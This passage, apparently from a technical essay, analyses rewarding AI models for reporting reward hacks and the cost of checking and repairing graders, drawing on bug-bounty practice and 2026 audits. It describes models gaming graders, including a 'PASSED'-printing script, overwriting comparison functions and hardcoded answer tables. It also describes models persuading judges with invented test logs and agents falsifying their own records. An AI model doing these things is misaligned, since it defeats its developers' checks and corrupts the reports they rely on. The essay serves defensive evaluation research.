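When a report needs judgment, the February proposal would have several large models review it with different prompts and then ask a person to confirm their decision. The benefit depends on how the developer combines the verdicts. The table assumes that each judge accepts 95% of true reports and 5% of false ones, that the judges' errors are independent, and that a model again reports 10,000 tasks, 100 of which are flawed.

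| Rule for accepting a report | True reports accepted | False reports accepted | True share of accepted reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge accepts it | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| At least two of three accept it | 99.3% | 0.7% | 58% |
| All three accept it | 86% | 0.01% | 99% |

Requiring all three judges to agree removes nearly all the false reports, but it also lowers the acceptance rate for real ones to 86%. With a reward of 1.1, reporting is worthwhile only if that rate is at least 91%, so a model that found a real flaw would earn more by exploiting it. The two-out-of-three rule avoids this problem but leaves about 171 accepted reports for people to check, 72 of them false. At 15 minutes each, that would take about 43 hours.

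Real judges can share weaknesses, though, which would make the last row much more like the first. Giving the judges different evidence may help more than giving them different prompts.

Reflection AI did something like this when it trained its Beam model. One judge examined the code and the tests whenever a submission passed, and successful hacks received no reward. Other judges looked at groups of attempts at the same task. If every attempt had failed, they investigated whether the task was difficult, poorly specified or broken. If some had succeeded, they looked for gaps in the tests and for hidden tests that relied on unsupported assumptions.

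A judge that sees other attempts at the same task can catch false reports that look convincing on their own. If a model reports that a task is impossible but six other attempts have solved it honestly, the report is wrong.

People can't confirm every report before training continues, because many attempts run at once and stopping for each report would halt progress. A developer could reward reports based on the judges' verdict and have people review a random sample soon afterwards. If only 16% of accepted reports were true, a sample of 20 would contain about 17 false ones, so even a small review would reveal the problem. The February proposal adds that if a model has deceived the judges, the developer may need to restart training from a version saved before the deception earned any reward.

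### Training against the judge

The calculations so far treat the chance of accepting a false report as fixed, but the main objection to rewarding reports is that training will raise that chance. Suppose the judge accepts 2% of false reports in plain language and 40% of those that include an invented test log. With a reward of 1.1 and no penalty, the first kind earns 0.022 on average and the second earns 0.44. Training would reinforce the second kind, even if the model rarely produced it at first. The penalty of 0.06 would no longer help, because the second kind would still earn about 0.40.

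A developer who measured the judge's accuracy only before training would have missed this problem. The developer could look for it by giving a sample of reports to a second judge whose verdicts never affect the reward. If the training judge's acceptance rate kept rising and the second judge's didn't, the model would probably be learning to persuade the training judge.

The best answer to this objection is for the developer to run the exploit rather than rely on the model's account of it, because an invented log has no effect on the reward that the grader returns. Developers need to take this precaution with any evidence a model supplies. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents in the July 2026 OpenAI incident had falsified parts of their own records.

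A judge may still have to decide whether the submission does the task, but the developer can narrow that question. For the sample Roman numeral report, a program runs the four-entry table on 5 and gets an empty string. The judge then sees only the task description, the input and the output, and decides whether `roman(5)` should have returned "V". It never reads the model's explanation, so polished writing and claims of certainty can't influence it.

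The model still chooses the input, and training could teach it to choose misleading ones. For example, it might submit a correct table of all 3,999 answers, then claim to have found a hack because the table gives an error for 0 while the reference solution returns an empty string. A careless judge might accept the report, since the submission would earn full reward and behave differently from the reference solution. But if the developer has recorded that the task covers only 1 to 3999, a program can reject the input before any judge sees it.

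## Checking the fix and comparing the costs

GitLab suggests that engineers who relied on HackerOne's reproduction of a flaw set aside time to reproduce it themselves, because they may have to repeat this once there is a fix. GitLab pays the rest of the bounty when the fix ships.

### Retesting a security fix

Retesting means running the original exploit again after the repair. On HackerOne, the vendor normally invites the researcher who reported the flaw and pays them at least $50, with a suggested range of $50 to $500. The researcher states whether the flaw is still there and how they checked. According to HackerOne's *Retesting*, they are paid whichever answer they give, so the payment gives them no reason to hide a failed fix. If the flaw remains, the report goes back to "Triaged". Intigriti, another bounty platform, gives researchers 5 to 30 days to retest and advises vendors to test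 the fix themselves first, according to its *Submission retests*.

Software can also do the retesting. AWS sells an agent that retests a finding and marks it "Resolved" if it can't reproduce the flaw. But an exploit can also stop working because the patch broke the program. The system in *The History Is the Detector* (2026) therefore runs the exploit with the patch and then without it. The exploit has to fail the first time and work the second.

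Even then, the patch may block only that exploit. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI agents on patching 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. The best three stopped the original exploit more than 97% of the time, but stopped all the researchers' variants only 75–82% of the time. Only about half of their patches also left normal behaviour intact. Across all 11 agents, checking only the original exploit inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average.

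A flaw from an older benchmark shows how this happens. In mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, the compiler should pack a call's arguments into an array if there are 15 or more. Because of a wrong number in the compiler, it sometimes didn't, and the program crashed later when it tried to read the array. An agent added a check where the program crashed. This stopped the reported crash, but a similar array operation could still crash the program, and some inputs now silently gave wrong answers.

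A vendor can look for such damage by comparing the patched program with the old one. *DeepDiff* (2026) treats the vulnerable program as correct on every input it handles without crashing, so it needs no reference patch. Reviewers can also read the patch. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) says expert review is usually reliable but takes too much work for today's backlogs. *PatchIsland* (2026) reports that the organisers of a US government contest for automated patching still checked the submitted patches by hand. Nitu's system at Splunk can mark a flaw "partially fixed" and records any way around the fix.

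### What counts as a repaired grader

A repair to a grader should likewise count only if the reference solution still passes and the exploit now fails. The developer should also run the exploit on the old grader in the same setup. If it no longer earns full reward there, the retest may be broken.

Here are three possible repairs to the Roman numeral grader. The table assumes the reference solution doesn't use a dictionary, Python's name for a lookup table.

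| Change to the grader | Reference | Four-entry table | Same table with 5 added | Converter without the 400 step | Table of all 3,999 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also test 5 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reject any function with a dictionary | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Test all 3,999 numbers | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

All three repairs satisfy the rule. But a model can get around the extra test by adding one entry to its table, and the ban on dictionaries rejects a correct solution. The rule is a minimum requirement, and many repairs written by models don't meet it.

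### Repair tests written by models

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* tried to repair 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks, eight of which were actually hackable. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote extra tests meant to fail on the known exploits, and an LLM judge voted three times on whether each test would block its exploit. The audit repeated the experiment with variations. In three of the four runs, it first discarded any test that failed on the reference solution, then asked the judge about the rest.

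In the main run with this check, 105 tests gave a clear result on the reference solution, and 65 of them (61.9%) failed. Some used a wrong import path or passed the same argument twice. One expected a function that encodes HTML characters to decode them. Adding these tests to the grader would have made correct solutions fail.

The judge was not much help. Over the four runs, it decided 92 times that a test blocked its exploit. Running the tests settled 61 of these cases, and the judge was right in 31 of those 61.

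| What happened when the audit ran the test | Run without the reference check | Three runs with it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on the reference and failed on the exploit, so the judge was right | 5 | 26 | 31 |
| Failed on the reference | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Passed on both, so it blocked nothing | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 19 | 42 | 61 |

Checking the reference first removed one kind of error. In runs with this check, the judge was still wrong in 16 of 42 cases (38%), because it approved tests that the exploit also passed. Anyone who has the exploit can check this by running the test on it, so there is little reason to ask a judge.

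Because of these errors, the judge greatly overestimated how many tasks the audit had repaired. In the run without the reference check, its verdicts implied that 7 of the 8 hackable tasks were fixed, meaning that some test blocked every confirmed exploit for the task. Execution confirmed only one. This run gives the fairest comparison because the mix-up of exploit files described earlier affected the other three. Eight tasks is a small sample, and Sonnet 4 is an old model.

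The audit later did much better. It confirmed 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith training data and produced working tests for 290 of them (90%), meaning tests that the reference passes and the wrong patch fails. No test met both conditions for the other 34. The audit also produced working tests for all nine wrong patches it found in a sample from Open-SWE-Traces, a public training set from NVIDIA.

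This is consistent with the earlier failures, because a model can write many bad tests and still be useful if a program discards them. The job was also easier, since each test had to block one wrong patch, while a repaired task in the first experiment had to resist every known exploit.

### Repairs that reject honest work

Testing a repaired grader on a reference solution shows only that it accepts one correct answer. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. In repeated rounds, one model attacked a grader and another repaired it. For KernelBench, in which models write fast programs for graphics chips, the researchers checked each repair only against the reference solution.

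On the evaluated task, the repaired grader reduced the success rate of publicly known exploits from 62% to 0%, but it also reduced the success rate of honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro from 98% to 0%. It blocked a standard function for loading custom code, even though the task's instructions demonstrate that function. The reference solution still passed because it never calls the function. A model given one of the rejected honest solutions then relaxed two of the checks. This restored the honest success rate to 98%, and the exploits still failed.

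For Terminal Bench, a set of terminal tasks, a model also had to solve the task from scratch after each repair. The rate of honest success still fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task about fitting a statistical model, a new test stopped agents from faking a successful fit, but it also rejected solutions that added a common and legitimate adjustment. Other tasks can't be repaired by changing the grader. In one, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

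*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used three checks on every repair. A model reviewed the change, the repaired grader had to accept a collection of known honest solutions, and another model had to solve the task without help. After up to 15 rounds, Claude Opus 5's honest success rate on 102 Terminal Bench tasks was 91.2%, compared with 93.1% before any repairs. Without the checks, it was 71.2%.

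One repair passed all 11 known solutions and then rejected a new correct one, because its list of files to copy to the grader omitted a file that the new solution needed. Developers should therefore keep every honest solution they collect and ask for a new one after each repair. In the Roman numeral task, keeping the table of all 3,999 answers would reveal the problem with banning dictionaries.

The repairs cut the success rate of Opus 5's attacks from 69.9% to 12.1%, but the model still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts when it could read the grader's code. In one task, the attacker disabled the function that compared expected and actual results. The repair added a new comparison function, and the attacker overwrote that one too. This is a good reason to have the reporter attack the grader again after a repair, as one of the 2026 bounty proposals would.

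### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

The largest repair of this kind with published labour figures covers the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. AI agents and a human auditor flagged 200 tasks for close review, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking whether each complaint was right and correcting the task where they could.

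The 404 hours work out to about two hours per flagged task. Averaging them over the 480 changed tasks would give a misleading 50 minutes, because most of those tasks received their changes in a later review, and 223 of those changes affected only files used for grading.

To check a rewritten task description, the engineers had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original description nor the reference solution, do the task from the new text alone. They accepted the rewrite only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. This is a good way to find out whether the grader still requires something the description doesn't mention.

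Dan and colleagues also blocked some hacks. The old grader ran in the agent's own container, so an agent could earn full marks by replacing Python with a script that printed "PASSED". The new one grades each patch in a fresh container. The reference patch now passes on all 642 tasks, and an empty patch fails on all of them.

However, the engineers generally didn't write new tests. Of the 34 tasks whose main problem was weak tests, the project discarded 33 and repaired the other by adding one check. Other weak tests evidently remained. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the new version with Claude Sonnet 5.5, once with the tests hidden and once with them visible. It confirmed hacks on 23. Another 35 had a passing patch that the probes couldn't confirm or rule out as a hack, so the share this attacker could hack was between 23%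 and 58%. The audit then produced a working test for each of the 23 tasks with confirmed hacks.

The 404 hours of expert work made the benchmark much less likely to reject correct solutions, but many tasks still accept wrong ones. Blind solving and submitting an empty patch don't reveal these tasks, because neither is an attempt to cheat.

### What each step costs

The table compares the costs of handling a security report and a reward hack report. The figures in each column can't be added to get a total, partly because they come from different projects and partly because a human's first review of a security report often includes the rerun.

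| Step | Security report | Reward hack report |
|---|---|---|
| First review | 30–60 minutes for an engineer at Elastic, or two to three hours at Splunk; $0.50–$1.15 for Elastic's AI | Almost nothing if a program runs the exploit before anyone reads the report |
| Rerun | $0.80–$4.90 for Elastic's AI; over four hours for the analysts in Mu's study | About a second of computing for a short function, but hours for a long agent task |
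| Proof of task failure | Usually part of the rerun | 1 to 6 cents per patch for model-written probes, if there is a reference solution |
| Dispute | Up to three business days for the vendor to respond, then mediation; no published cost | Perhaps 15 minutes of a person's time for each unclear case |
| Repair | The engineers' time, plus $50–$500 for a retest | $1–$6 in model use per confirmed repair in the audit's first experiment; about two engineer-hours per flagged SWE-Bench Pro task |

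The repair figure of $1–$6 is the cost of each of the audit's four runs divided by the number of tasks that run actually fixed, which was one or two. The hacker-fixer experiments cost more. Zhong, Segal and colleagues estimate they spent $5,000 on model use for up to 177 tasks, or roughly $28 per task, though this includes comparisons that a developer wouldn't need.

### The cost of a checked patch

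The audit published enough spending data to separate the cost of finding hacks from the cost of checking them. Its three rounds of attacks with Sonnet 5.5 on SWE-bench Verified cost $10.18 and produced 232 passing patches. Comparing the text eliminated 34 copies of the true fix at no cost. Probing the other 198 cost $4.18, so each of those candidates cost about 5 cents to find and 2 cents to check.

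The training data already contained patches that had earned a reward, so the audit only had to pay for checking.

| Source of the patches | Spending on checks | Patches with a clear result | Cost per patch | Cost per patch judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | $45.88 | 873 | 5.3 cents | 76 cents |
| R2E-Gym | $26.75 | 485 | 5.5 cents | $1.03 |
| Open-SWE-Traces | $2.51 | 384 | 0.7 cents | 28 cents |

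The last column uses the first reviewer's count of wrong patches for SWE-smith and R2E-Gym. The check on Open-SWE-Traces was probably cheaper because a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote the probes.

A software vendor pays for a reporter's search only when it pays a bounty, but a developer whose own model is the reporter pays for all the computing, including searches that find nothing. Much of that computing may be a normal training cost, since the model would be attempting the tasks anyway.

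These figures cover only model usage fees. Running the patches also took a few hours of container time. The reference solutions already existed, so they cost the audit nothing, and models did all the reviewing of the training patches.

Having engineers read the patches would cost far more than running the probes. If an engineer costs $100 an hour and needs 15 minutes per patch, each reading costs $25. Reading all 169 disputed SWE-smith patches would add $4.84 to the cost of each of the 873 checked patches, about 90 times the cost of the probes. Reading only the 36 on which the model reviewers disagreed would add $1.03. With the probes, the total would be about $1.08 per checked patch, plus the cost of the model reviews.

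### When there is no reference solution

If the developer has no reference solution to compare submissions with, somebody can write one or read every report. Suppose writing a reference takes two hours and costs $200, and reading a report still takes 15 minutes. The table shows the cost per report.

| Reports about the same task | A reference exists | Somebody writes a reference | A person reads every report |
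|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.08 | $201 | $25 |
| 10 | $1.08 | $21 | $25 |
| 100 | $1.08 | $3 | $25 |

On these assumptions, writing a reference saves time once a task has at least nine reports. Two hours is an optimistic estimate for writing one for a large feature, which could take days. The 15-minute estimate may also be too low, because a reader with no reference has to work out the right answer.

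The developer can avoid much of this cost if the report names an input and the correct output, as the sample report does. A judge can check a single answer against the task description for a few cents, and a person can do it in a minute.

Repairing the grader is harder without a reference solution, because the developer also needs to know that correct solutions still pass. A test for 5 is obviously safe, but a test of all 3,999 numbers requires 3,999 right answers, and a developer that had those would already have a reference solution.
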